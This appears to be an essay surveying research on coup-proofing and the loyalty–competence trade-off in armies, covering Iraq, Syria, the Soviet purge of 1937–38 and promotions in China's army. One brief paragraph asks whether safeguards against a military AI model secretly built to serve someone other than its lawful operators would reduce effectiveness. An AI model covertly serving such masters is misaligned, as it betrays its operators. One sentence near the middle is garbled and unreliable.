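# Coup-proofing and the trade-off between loyalty and military effectiveness, in armies and in military AI

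## What coup-proofing is and how fighting power is judged

Coup-proofing is the set of measures a regime takes to keep its own armed forces from overthrowing it. A ruler might choose officers for their loyalty, keep a second army near the capital, or have several secret services watch the main army. Much of the early research dealt with Arab dictatorships. Most scholars in the field report that many of the measures that keep an army obedient also make it worse at fighting foreign enemies.

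A coup is an illegal attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove the ruler. The most important part of this definition is that the plotters are insiders. The political scientist Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, has in mind a small armed group that already belongs to the apparatus it seizes. Rebels in a civil war come from outside the government. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, complains that students of internal conflict have often ignored this difference. Assassination also differs from a coup, because an assassin may kill a ruler without taking control of anything.

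A coup threatens the regime, meaning the people and institutions that govern a state, while foreign conquest usually threatens the state as well. After a successful coup, different people give the orders, but the country has the same borders and much the same army. The regime decides how the army promotes, trains and commands its officers. A ruler may therefore accept a weaker army in return for protection from coups, since much of the harm from that weakness falls on the state. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States routed Iraq's army in Kuwait and revolts broke out in the south and the Kurdish north, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

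### Five measures in three countries

Later writers mostly start from Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, a study of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia by an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The region had given rulers good reason to worry. Between March 1949 and the end of 1980 plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states, and half of them succeeded. Syria alone went through fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Then Hafez al-Asad took power there in 1970, Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, and both men still ruled when Quinlivan wrote, in spite of military defeats. He found five things that their regimes shared with the Saudi monarchy:

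1. They gave the posts that matter most in a coup to people tied to the ruler by family, ethnic group or religion.
2. They built an armed force parallel to the regular army.
3. They ran several security agencies with overlapping jurisdictions, which watched the army and one another.
4. They encouraged "expertness", or technical skill, in the regular military.
5. They found the money to pay for all this.

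A regime that relies on kin and co-religionists is limited by how many of them there are. The Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, made up about 12 percent of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 percent of the population. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, Syria would have had 13.7 of them per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000, while a conflict like Northern Ireland's may require 20. A minority of that size can just about control a country, but it cannot fill a large field army as well. On Iraqi age figures, a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply the roughly 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers of a single division, even if every man in the age group serves. Saddam's own tribe was about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population. A regime that wants a large army therefore has to arm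 people it does not trust, and the other measures on Quinlivan's list are largely ways to manage that risk.

Parallel forces such as the Saudi National Guard and Iraq's Republican Guard answer to the ruler through a chain of command that bypasses the defence ministry. They need to be able to engage any disloyal units that get near the ruler, but not to beat the whole regular army. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army along the country's edges and placed National Guard garrisons between it and the capital. A parallel force can also threaten the ruler itself. In 1984, while Asad was recovering from a serious illness, his brother Rifaat sent the Defense Companies, the parallel force he commanded, into Damascus. Asad had already brought other trusted units into the city, and Rifaat backed down after the two brothers met face to face.

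The case for several security agencies is similar. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then the Iraqi regime's only security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup himself, and Iraq's agencies multiplied afterwards.

Definitions of coup-proofing differ on whether it includes buying loyalty. Oil paid for guards and subsidies in Saudi Arabia and Iraq, while the poorer Syrian regime rewarded its supporters with import licences and tolerated smuggling by its security officials. Sudduth uses the term only for measures that reduce the military's capability to stage a coup, and treats payments that make officers less willing to stage one as a separate strategy. The distinction makes sense because a richer army is also better equipped to seize power, and statistical studies that Sudduth reviews find that higher military spending is associated with more successful coups.

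In Quinlivan's account, these measures reduce fighting power when they put the best units in the wrong place or under the wrong headquarters. They do not make every soldier worse. Guard units had better weapons, higher pay and longer service than the regulars, and individual units could be quite good. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 gives him something close to a controlled comparison. Egypt and Syria had each just received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt put its T-62s in the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the attack. Syria gave its T-62s to its Republican Guard and two other favoured divisions, and launched the initial assault without them. Nearly all the Syrian T-62s eventually fought, but in a series of desperate attempts to break through after the surprise had gone.

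The measures may not prevent coups as reliably as the long reigns of Asad and Saddam suggest. Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his cases cannot show how many rulers took the same precautions and fell anyway. Sudduth describes the results of larger statistical comparisons as mixed. One study finds fewer coup attempts where paramilitary forces are large relative to the regular army, but no effect from the number of separate forces. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, an article covering the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and keeps a ruler in office longer, but that the general risk of a coup stays high.

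### Four areas of policy, each in two versions

Expertness is the weakest item on Quinlivan's list. Quinlivan reasons that a skilled officer can work out how much force it would take to defeat the guard units, and will conclude that he needs more units. He then has to recruit more conspirators and exchange more messages, which makes the security services more likely to catch him. An officer who sees this may never attempt a coup. Talmadge argues the opposite. Officers who win battles easily can also organize plots, and their troops may follow them. Training exercises also give them a pretext for moving armed units into useful positions. Regimes that fear coups therefore hold military skill down.

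Talmadge seems to me

an this as a strong tendency, since the article warns against categorical predictions, and as a tendency it is the more convincing view. Quinlivan's evidence for expertness is that all three states built military academies and staff colleges, which does not show what the regimes then let their graduates practise. He himself notes that the Saudi air force commonly restricted fuel for training flights.

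Talmadge builds a typology from this argument, based on four areas of policy that almost every military has to manage for itself. Talmadge calls these areas organizational practices and describes how each looks in an army built for conventional war and in one built to prevent coups.

| Area | Version suited to conventional war | Version suited to preventing coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Merit in battle or training decides; incompetent officers lose their commands | Loyalty and family, ethnic or sectarian ties decide; proven skill in combat can harm a career |
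| Training | Rigorous, realistic and frequent, in small and large units | Limits on live fire and on the size and number of units that exercise, especially near the capital |
| Command | Officers in the field decide a great deal, within one clear chain | Headquarters decides even tactical matters; the ruler controls key units directly; officers rotate often |
| Information | Reports pass freely up, down and between units | Officers have little contact across units and fear to report bad news; agents watch for plots |

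Both columns are ideal types. Talmadge places North Vietnam, Israel and the United States very close to the first column. Her examples of the second are Iraq for much of Saddam's rule, Argentina under the junta of 1976 to 1983 and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941. A regime can also apply different versions to different units of one army, as South Vietnam and Iraq both did. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) tests the scheme on those two states and their wartime enemies, North Vietnam and Iran.

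### Fighting well is not the same as winning

Judging whether a practice weakens an army requires a measure of how well the army fights, separate from whether it wins. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, the doctoral thesis behind the later work, uses "battlefield effectiveness" to mean the fighting power a force generates from the resources it has. Germany fought very well in both world wars but lost them, and the Soviet Union beat Finland in 1939–40 despite fighting very poorly.

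Effectiveness also has to be separated from resources. Talmadge compared battle deaths in interstate wars since 1945 with an index of material strength that combines population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, troop numbers and military spending. If strength turned directly into the power to inflict losses, a state with twice its enemy's score would suffer half its enemy's deaths. Many of the cases come close to this pattern, so resources clearly matter, but a surprising number are far from it, and the idea of effectiveness has to explain that gap.

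Talmadge judges an army by three tasks of rising difficulty. Unit cohesion means soldiers stand and fight under fire and do not desert, surrender or flee in disorder. Basic tactics include handling weapons properly, using terrain for cover, and carrying out an ambush or an orderly retreat. Complex operations require different parts of the force, such as tanks, infantry and artillery, to work together under an overall plan while junior commanders improvise within it. Talmadge rates an army as excellent if it can do all three and adequate if it manages only the first two. An army that holds together but lacks tactical skill is mediocre, and one that falls apart on contact with the enemy is poor.

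The scale doesn't measure whether an army is fighting the right kind of war. American units in Vietnam could mostly do all three things, but for years their enemy avoided the battles they had prepared for. Talmadge therefore considers only conventional wars between states.

Many statistical studies use the loss-exchange ratio, which compares the two sides' casualties, because casualties are relatively easy to count. The version Talmadge describes divides the attacker's casualties by the defender's. If the attacker loses 300 soldiers and the defender loses 100, the ratio is 3. If the attacker loses only 150, the ratio falls to 1.5, which is a better result for the attacker. Attackers tend to lose more soldiers than defenders do, so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the attacker was less capable. Other authors invert the fraction, so a higher number means the attacker did better.

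Raw casualty counts mislead because opposite kinds of behaviour can produce the same number. American losses in the 1991 Gulf War were low because, by many accounts, skilled troops shielded themselves from enemy fire. South Korean losses in 1950 could be low because units retreated or collapsed. Heavy losses may come from commanders who repeat a failed attack, as on the Western Front in the First World War, or from good soldiers who fight to the death, as German troops did in the winter of 1944–45. Loss ratios have the same problem. A defending force that flees after losing 20 soldiers and killing 30 attackers has the same ratio, 1.5 attackers killed per defender lost, as one that fights stubbornly until 2,000 defenders and 3,000 attackers are dead.

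Talmadge therefore reads casualties in context and asks a fixed list of questions about what each unit could do. This gives more detail but relies on judgement, because a researcher who already knows how a battle ended has to decide how much initiative a battalion showed. Casualty ratios cover far more wars but give much less detail about each. A finding that appears in both kinds of evidence deserves more trust.

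### How much politicians interfere, and how

An older explanation of how well armies fight is the extent to which politicians stay out of military affairs. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington distinguished two forms of civilian control. Under objective control, politicians leave military affairs to the officers and keep politics out of the officer corps. He argued that this fosters a professional outlook, which makes officers both obedient and good at war. Under subjective control, politicians secure obedience by politicizing the officer corps, which Huntington expected to make the army fight worse.

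Talmadge replies that the form of political intervention matters more than its amount. Argentina's military had full autonomy under the junta but performed badly in the Falklands. Hitler, Saddam and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, all kept intense personal control over their officers, with very different results in the field. The German army had extreme autonomy in the First World War and extreme civilian intervention in the Second, and fought well at the tactical level in both. These brief examples don't prove that Talmadge's four areas are the right ones, but they make it hard to believe that the amount of intervention alone determines how well an army fights. A ruler who dismisses generals for losing battles interferes as much as one who dismisses them for winning, but only the second weakens the army by doing so.

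States that put AI into their armed forces may face a similar problem if an insider or a foreign intelligence service has secretly built a model to serve someone other than its lawful operators. Would safeguards against such a model reduce fighting power, as measures against disloyal officers do, and which would reduce it most?

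## Why a ruler may prefer a weaker army

A ruler with enemies needs armed protectors, but protectors strong enough to defend him are also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015). The loyalty–competence trade-off is the same problem in appointments, where the ruler has to choose between able subordinates and loyal ones.

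Several scholars have modeled these problems formally, and most conclude that a ruler will sometimes keep his army weaker than the threat from his enemies warrants. They disagree about when he does this and whether he does it by appointing bad generals.

### Why coups usually outrank foreign war

Talmadge argues that regimes organize their armies against the "dominant, proximate threat" to their own rule, and that this threat is usually a coup. Most other dangers leave a ruler time to react, and often to recover from misjudging them. Protests rarely become revolutions overnight, so a government can make concessions or use force along the way. Insurgents often fight far from the capital, and even a full-scale invasion seldom captures the centre of a country at once. A coup happens quickly, and the side that moves first may take everything, so a ruler who underestimates his own officers rarely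 gets a chance to correct the mistake.

Talmadge therefore expects regimes to put protection against coups first almost every time, even when the foreign threat is serious. A foreign threat can displace the fear of coups, but only slowly and in part. Stalin moved towards practices suited to conventional war during the Second World War, after Germany had become the greatest danger to his own rule as well as to the country.

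Researchers cannot directly observe how much a ruler fears a coup. If they inferred the fear from restrictions on training and then used it to explain those restrictions, they would be arguing in a circle. Talmadge avoids this by using two indicators that they can check in advance.

A regime's risk of a coup depends partly on the strength of its institutions, meaning a working bureaucracy, organized parties and accepted procedures for succession. One-man dictatorships are weak in this sense because a rival needs to arrest or kill only the leader and perhaps a few people around him. Military dictatorships have set a dangerous precedent by taking power in a coup themselves. Single-party states tend to be more secure, which may be why communist China could field capable armies in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962. Democracy alone doesn't protect a government. Talmadge counts three coups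 in Turkey between 1960 and 1980 and four in Bangladesh between 1975 and 2007, and attributes such coups to the weak institutions of young democracies.

The other indicator is the history of relations between governments and officers. A coup or attempted coup within living memory is the clearest warning. Talmadge also looks for deep social divisions between the ruler and the officer corps, officers inherited from a former regime or colonial power, insubordination, and civilians who would welcome military rule.

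A regime that doesn't fear coups can build an army for conventional war, but it may choose not to, because such an army is expensive and of little use to a secure government with peaceful neighbours. Regimes threatened by both their neighbours and their own officers face a harder choice, because the two threats call for opposite policies on promotion, training, command and information. Talmadge doubts that a separate guard force lets a ruler avoid this choice, since even a good paramilitary force might lose to a capable professional army.

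### The able vizier

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model the trade-off formally in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A vizier was a chief minister in many Muslim monarchies, and in the model he stands for any powerful subordinate. The ruler hires a vizier to protect him against an outside enemy who may be weak or strong. An able vizier is better at judging the enemy, and therefore at judging when betrayal would benefit him. A less able one misses some of these opportunities and stays loyal more often. A ruler in a weaker position has more to fear from a well-judged betrayal, so he will give up more ability in his vizier to avoid it.

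A less able vizier also needs less pay to stay loyal, as McMahon and Slantchev explain in their summary of the model. But the ruler won't hire a complete fool, who would waste resources because he couldn't tell whether the enemy was weak.

One of the model's two authors called it a "toy model", like the models of the atom in school physics, in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), and warned that such models are often impractical for precise forecasts. The more serious limitation is that the model defines competence as the vizier's skill in reading the situation, which McMahon and Slantchev object has no bearing on whether he can defeat the enemy. If a less competent vizier also made defeat more likely, the ruler would have much less reason to choose one. The model therefore describes a security chief or a political adviser better than it describes a general.

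A later model brings the danger closer to a coup. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, a blog post, previews work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the subordinate himself may try to take the ruler's place. Three outcomes are possible, and Gehlbach names each after a historical example:

- Some rulers do without a right-hand man altogether, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. This is likely when the ruler is too inept to trust that he would win a contest for power, or when power is so lucrative that any deputy would be tempted to seize it.
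- Most rulers who take a deputy choose one of middling ability, such as Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov.
- A very able ruler can afford a very able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk could with İsmet İnönü in Turkey.

These names illustrate the results but don't test them. Still, the preference for middling subordinates also appears in a model where the threat comes from the subordinate, so it doesn't depend on the outside enemy in Egorov and Sonin's model.

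### The trade-off in numbers

A made-up example shows how the ruler's choice can change with the foreign threat. Suppose he can set the competence of his army, *c*, anywhere from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as an army can be). The chance that the army overthrows him is *kc*, so *k* is the danger from a fully competent army. The chance that a foreign enemy brings him down is *t*(1 − *c*), so *t* is the danger he would face with a useless army. To stay in power he has to survive both:

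survival = (1 − *kc*)(1 − *t*(1 − *c*))

With *k* fixed at 0.4, the results are:

| Foreign danger *t* | Best competence *c* | Survival at the best *c* | Survival at *c* = 0 | Survival at *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 61% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 60% | 20% | 60% |

In the middle row, raising competence from 0.75 to 1 would cut the foreign danger from 12.5 percent to zero but raise the coup danger from 30 to 40 percent, so the ruler's overall chance of survival would fall from 61.25 to 60 percent.

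The general solution is *c* = 1/2 + 1/(2*k*) − 1/(2*t*), with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. At *k* = 0.4, the ruler wants a useless army (*c* = 0) when *t* is below about 0.29 and the best possible army (*c* = 1) when *t* is above about 0.67.

The top row also shows that a regime's interests can diverge from the state's. A ruler who chooses a useless army leaves the country with a 20 percent chance of defeat that a competent army would remove. He does so because a competent army would double his own risk of losing power, from 20 to 40 percent.

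All of this assumes that *k* stays the same however dangerous the foreign enemy is. McMahon and Slantchev reject that assumption.

### Whoever seizes power inherits the enemy

A general who overthrows the ruler still has to deal with the ruler's enemies. When officers in Mali deposed President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, the state still faced the same Tuareg rebellion. McMahon and Slantchev argue that the usual statement of the guardianship dilemma leaves this out. A general who expects to lose the country to an invader soon after a coup has less reason to attempt one.

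In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler picks a general and gives him resources. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is in power afterwards faces the external threat, which can be foreign or domestic. The general's strength is his competence multiplied by his resources. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set the value of ruling at 1, the value of the general's existing privileges at 0.25, the loss he incurs by attempting a coup at 0.30, and the strength of the ruler's own guards at 1.

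If a general has a strength of 4 and the external enemy has a strength of 1, a coup succeeds with probability 4/5, and the general then beats the enemy with probability 4/5. The coup is worth 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34 to him and loyalty is worth 4/5 × 0.25 = 0.20, so he rebels. If the enemy has a strength of 4, the general would beat it only half the time. The coup is then worth 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 and loyalty 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the same general with the same army stays loyal.

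A ruler who knows the size of the threat can size his army accordingly. Against the enemy of strength 4, the army worth paying for has a strength of 4, and the ruler can safely provide it. Against the enemy of strength 1, he would like an army of strength 3, but a general with an army that strong would rebel. He therefore limits it to about 2.2, which lowers its chance of beating the enemy from 75 to 69 percent. Although the graver threat keeps the general loyal, the ruler survives the stronger enemy only half the time.

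The ruler in this model never wants a less competent general. An army's strength is its general's competence multiplied by its resources, and the ruler pays only for the resources. He could get an army of strength 4 from a general with a competence of 16 and a quarter of a unit of resources, or from one with a competence of 4 and one unit. The two armies are equally dangerous to him, but the first is cheaper. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that rulers don't have to choose between loyal and competent generals, and they find some support in the careers of Iraqi commanders after the war with Iran.

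This objection is narrower than it looks. McMahon and Slantchev's ruler still cuts his army's budget to weaken it when he has to, and they say he always puts his own survival ahead of the external threat. Their result also depends on the ruler being able to offset a general's skill by giving him less equipment. But a successful officer can attract a following, as Talmadge points out, and a smaller budget doesn't take that away. If skill helps a plotter in ways that budget cuts can't offset, a ruler has a reason to avoid the ablest candidate.

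The made-up example can include the effect of an inherited enemy by making the coup danger shrink as the foreign danger grows, for instance with *k* = 0.4(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.5, *k* falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the best *c* rises from 0.75 to 1. At *t* = 0.2, the best *c* is still 0 because such a mild threat does little to reduce the coup danger. With these formulas, a ruler can even become safer as the enemy grows stronger, but only because the example assumes that a fully competent army stops every foreign attack. In McMahon and Slantchev's graphs, a stronger enemy lowers the ruler's chances.

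### When the army knows more than the ruler

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, no coup would happen if rulers always knew the size of the threat, because the ruler would never give the general enough resources to make one worthwhile. Real coups are common, and McMahon and Slantchev attribute them to disagreement about the threat. Armies specialize in assessing enemies, so officers may know things the ruler doesn't.

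In the same example, the ruler can overestimate or underestimate the enemy. If the ruler is sure the enemy has a strength of 4 and builds an army to match, but the general knows the true figure is 1, the general rebels for the reason given above. If the ruler is sure the enemy has a strength of 1 and builds the army of 2.2, but the true figure is 4, the general stays loyal. However, he beats the enemy only about 35 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent he would have managed with a properly equipped army.

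A ruler who is unsure how large a threat he faces has to risk one of these mistakes. If he thinks a small threat is likely enough, he keeps a small army that won't rebel whether the threat is small or large. If he thinks a large threat is more likely, he builds a bigger army and accepts that it will rebel if the threat proves small. Even then, he usually keeps it a little smaller than he otherwise would, so it may also be too weak for a large threat.

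The model implies that coups should be most likely after long periods of peace, when every threat is hypothetical and opinions about threats can diverge. Coups should be less likely in a crisis and least likely in a long war. Statistical studies do find fewer coups during wars and crises, but other explanations fit equally well. Soldiers at the front have fewer chances to plot, and a crisis may rally support for the government. The studies therefore don't show that disagreement about threats causes coups.

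### An army can also stand aside

An army can bring down a ruler without seizing power itself, by staying in its barracks while a crowd or a rebel force takes over. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) models this choice and argues that rulers fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. Officers who expect to keep their posts under the new government have little reason to fight for the old one, even if they would never attempt a coup themselves.

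In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, and that choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. A capable official whom the next ruler would want to employ has less to lose if the dictator falls.

In *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, an earlier conference paper, Paine argues that whether a ruler must trade effectiveness for loyalty depends on what the outsiders would do if they won. He compares a professional army with a "personalist" one, whose members owe their positions to the dictator and have poor prospects under anyone else. When the outsiders aren't revolutionaries, the professionals can expect to keep their posts under a new ruler, so they fight less hard than the personalist army. The personalist army is then both more loyal and more effective at repression,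 and the ruler faces no trade-off. When revolutionaries threaten the whole elite, the professionals can no longer expect to keep their posts, so they too have reason to fight hard. A ruler who faces a strong revolutionary movement may then choose the professionals for their greater skill and accept a higher risk of a coup.

The ruler in the made-up example could face the same choice. Suppose the probability of a rebellion is *t* = 0.8, and leave coups aside for now. He can have a personalist army with a competence of 0.5 that always fights for him, or a professional army with a competence of 1 that fights only 40 percent of the time. With the personalist army, he survives with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. The professional army defeats the rebels whenever it fights, but it stands aside 60 percent of the time, so he survives with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52 percent. The less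 competent army protects him better even with no risk of a coup.

Now suppose that the coup danger returns, with *k* = 0.4, and that the rebels intend to destroy the officer corps, so the professionals always fight. The professional army is now the better choice despite the coup risk, because it gives the ruler a 60 percent chance of survival, compared with 48 percent for the personalist army.

The outsider threats in Paine's argument are popular uprisings and rebellions, so it applies to foreign war only by analogy. Officers have a strong reason to resist a conqueror if they expect him to disband their army, and less reason if they expect to serve under him or a government he installs.

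### Where the predictions conflict

The models differ on whether a ruler wants able generals, largely because competence has different effects in each. In Egorov and Sonin's model, competence helps a subordinate recognize a good moment for betrayal, so a weak ruler avoids it. In Talmadge's theory, competence helps officers win battles and followers, so a regime that fears coups limits it. McMahon and Slantchev treat competence as a free substitute for weapons, so their ruler always wants more of it. Paine's ruler prioritizes competence only under narrow circumstances, because able officers may have a future without him.

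They also disagree about the effect of a growing threat. Talmadge expects a severe foreign threat to push a regime some way towards competence. McMahon and Slantchev expect the ruler to pick the ablest general at every level of threat and vary only the resources. These views predict different behaviour when a war ends. Saddam Hussein should have got rid of able commanders once the danger passed if he had tolerated them only because of it, but kept the ones the war had identified if he had wanted able commanders all along. Paine argues that the size of a threat isn't enough to predict an army's behaviour, because officers have little reason to fight a strong movement that would let them keep their posts.

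Predictions about how grave threats affect coups also conflict. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a threat that both sides understand never leads to a coup. In Paine's conference paper, a strong revolutionary threat makes a coup more likely because it leads the ruler to rely on professionals.

Scholars also disagree about how favouring the ruler's own ethnic or religious group affects an army. Most scholars of coup-proofing expect it to weaken the army because it shrinks the pool of talent. McMahon and Slantchev predict a stronger army, because a general who already benefits from the regime has less to gain from a coup and the ruler can trust him with more weapons. Their prediction requires the favoured group to contain competent people, which they think it usually will, since privileged groups tend to get better schooling and health care. That is plausible for a large minority but much less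 so for a group as small as Saddam's tribe, which might produce one excellent general but is unlikely to produce several hundred good battalion commanders.

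## Promotion by loyalty and purges of officers

A ruler who wants officers he can trust can promote loyal candidates when posts fall vacant, or he can dismiss, jail or kill the officers he distrusts. Promoting for loyalty passes over able officers, but most of them stay in the army, whereas a purge removes officers along with their knowledge and experience. A purge also leads the remaining officers to work out how to avoid the same fate.

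Favouritism lowers the ability of commanders more when the ruler has fewer loyal officers to choose from. Suppose ten colonels compete for a command, and their ability runs from 0 to 1 with every score equally likely. The best of the ten will score 0.91 on average. If the ruler trusts only five of them, and loyalty has nothing to do with ability, the best of the five will average 0.83. If he trusts only two, the better one will average 0.67. A large ruling party with thousands of loyal officers therefore loses little ability by insisting on loyalty.

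Less capable officers are sometimes more loyal, so promoting for loyalty does more harm to military effectiveness. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022), a study of Chinese officers, cites research by Scharpf and Gläßel on Argentina's dictatorship, which found that the least capable officers joined the secret police, partly because poor prospects elsewhere tied them to the regime. A ruler who selects officers for that kind of dependence will tend to get weak ones.

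Talmadge describes regimes that go further and demote or punish officers for being good at their jobs. In the example of the ten colonels, a ruler who barred the two best and appointed the third would still get an average score of 0.73, higher than if he chose the better of two trusted men. But punishing skill also changes how other officers behave. Under favouritism, a well-connected officer still gains by being good at his job, because he competes with other well-connected officers. Where skill attracts suspicion, a sensible officer hides it and leaves bold decisions to others, so the army loses initiative even among the officers it keeps.

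Outsiders often can't tell whether a ruler is purging senior officers because they are experienced or for some other reason. Senior officers usually are experienced, so a purge of the top ranks removes experience in either case.

### Why purges often come when the ruler is safe

Purges are risky because the intended victims may strike first. Koga argues in the doctoral thesis *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (2013) that dictators therefore wait until their rivals are temporarily weak. This happens just after a coup has brought a new dictator to power or after a coup has failed, because potential plotters then find it harder to coordinate another attempt. Koga tested this on a new dataset of military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003 and found that a lower risk of a coup made purges more likely.

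This goes against the usual assumption that rulers take the most precautions when they are in the most danger. It is compatible with Talmadge's view that fear of coups shapes armies, since a ruler may fear his officers for years before he gets a good chance to remove them. It also means that a wave of dismissals is poor evidence of an imminent plot.

A successful purge can also make a ruler more reckless abroad. Studies that Koga reviews find that dictators who have eliminated their strong rivals start more international conflicts, because nobody is left who could remove them for losing a war.

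### The Red Army, 1937–38

In June 1937 a closed military court tried Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of the Soviet Union's leading commanders, and other senior officers for a supposed "Military-Fascist Plot". Stalin had them shot, and the purge spread through the officer corps during the rest of 1937 and 1938.

Estimates of the size of the Red Army purge vary widely. Historians used to think it had claimed as many as 50,000 of some 100,000 officers. A HistoryNet article drawing on evidence from Russian archives puts the proportion at no more than 12.5 percent at its worst. It adds that the army's defenders had a motive to exaggerate, because a ruined officer corps shifted the blame for the disaster of 1941 onto Stalin. Peter Whitewood's 2012 thesis, *The Red Army and the Terror*, says the purge affected at least 35,000 army leaders. These two figures can't both describe the same losses unless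 the army had at least 280,000 officers, nearly three times the 100,000 assumed in the older estimate.

Part of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts. The security police arrested officers, and the courts sentenced many of them to prison or death. Separately, local party organizations expelled thousands of officers for associating with "enemies of the people" and, in 1938, with foreigners. The army then discharged them. Many of these cases began with local denunciations that Moscow didn't control. Discharge didn't always lead to arrest, and the army took thousands of officers back while the purge continued. A count of everyone who lost a post will therefore be much higher than a count of those who never returned.

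The figures for the highest ranks are firmer. Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, compiled biographies of the 1,863 officers who held general-grade ranks in 1936. The authorities arrested almost two thirds of them within two years and executed almost half. Officers were at greater risk if they held a higher rank, belonged to certain ethnic minorities or had earlier contacts abroad. The purge therefore fell hardest on the people with the most experience of command. None of these risk factors directly measures skill, though, so the pattern doesn't show that Stalin targeted officers because they were able.

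Scholars disagree about why Stalin purged the army with a world war approaching. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that he was trying to prevent a future conspiracy, not responding to an imminent one. Whitewood instead emphasizes Stalin's belief that foreign agents had infiltrated the army. Foreign contacts put officers at risk, which fits both explanations, because a ruler might see such officers as spies or as people who could become dangerous.

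Military History Now's *The Great Terror* (2015) notes that opinions also differ on how far the purge explains the Red Army's defeats in the summer of 1941. Rapid expansion would have left the army short of experienced commanders anyway. According to HistoryNet, it added almost 14,000 new officers in 1937 and 57,000 in 1938, together about twice Whitewood's minimum estimate of the number affected by the purge.

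A hypothetical example shows how much growth alone can dilute experience. Suppose an army with 100,000 experienced officers expands its officer corps to 250,000. Without a purge, 40 percent of the enlarged corps would have experience from before the expansion. Permanently removing 12,500 of the original officers would lower that share to 35 percent, and removing 25,000 would lower it to 30 percent. Growth accounts for most of the decline in each case. Expansion explains much less of the actual loss of experience at the top, where the state killed almost half of the people who already knew the work. They were harder to replace than lieutenants, whom an army can train fairly quickly, because an experienced corps commander takes more than three years to produce.

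Many of the army's weaknesses were also older than the purge. *Of Horses and Men* (Hill, 2016) describes Tukhachevsky's own report on the 1926 manoeuvres. He wrote that commanders made decisions "extremely slowly", headquarters were passive, and artillery often supported the infantry too late. He called initiative among commanders "an extremely rare phenomenon". Many officers were poorly educated peasants. In 1928 the army had only 22 regular rifle divisions and 41 territorial ones, which relied largely on part-time soldiers. The territorial system lasted until 1939. An artillery officer in one of these divisions recalled that his regiment was a complete unit for only one month a year.

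Political reliability already affected careers. A former lecturer in chemical warfare told American interviewers after the Second World War that soldiers in the 1930s spent perhaps one hour in five on political education. He said that doing well in it often mattered more for promotion than military skill.

These facts weaken the common claim that terror turned bold commanders into timid ones, since some were already timid in 1926, before the purge. But Hill also describes a very different army by 1936, with modern tanks and aircraft and innovative ideas for using them, though its commanders couldn't yet put those ideas into practice. Forward-looking leaders had driven that change, and the purge killed Tukhachevsky and many other senior commanders.

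The purge probably caused much of the shortage of experienced senior commanders, while expansion and poor schooling probably caused most of the shortage in the lower ranks. The effect of fear on the surviving officers is harder to isolate. They had seen colleagues denounced over a friendship or a foreign contact, so they had good reason to keep quiet and avoid responsibility. But political commissars also regained their authority over commanders in 1937, which made officers less free to act.

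### How Chinese leaders choose generals

Mattingly looks for favouritism in promotions, which can be studied without a purge. He compiled data on the careers of 1,231 senior officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), covering more than 10,000 appointments. Most of his analysis uses the 674 officers who served between 1978 and 2019 and reached at least the level of deputy commander or deputy commissar of a military region. He examines which of them became full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee (about 200 people) and which rose to a full general-level post.

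Loyalty is hard to observe, so Mattingly uses career ties as a proxy. An officer counts as tied to a top leader if he served in a military region or district while the future leader held a party or defence post there that brought civilians and officers together. In 2000, when Xi Jinping, now China's leader, was governor of Fujian province, the provincial government promised to halve its workforce, but Xi publicly exempted the province's defence forces. Xi would have met Wang Jiaocheng, an officer, at defence meetings in those years, and later promoted him to command the Shenyang Military Region.

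Mattingly uses two markers of competence, training at a college or military academy and combat experience since 1949. He had no access to officers' results in training exercises, which Chinese leaders can see and which might be a better guide. The table shows the chance of a full seat on the Central Committee, and how much of the difference remains after he controls for the other markers, age, decade and several other traits.

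| Marker | Chance without it | Chance with it | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career tie to a top leader | 21% | 41% | 15 points |
| College or academy training | 16% | 29% | 9 points |
| Combat experience since 1949 | 19% | 50% | 24 points |

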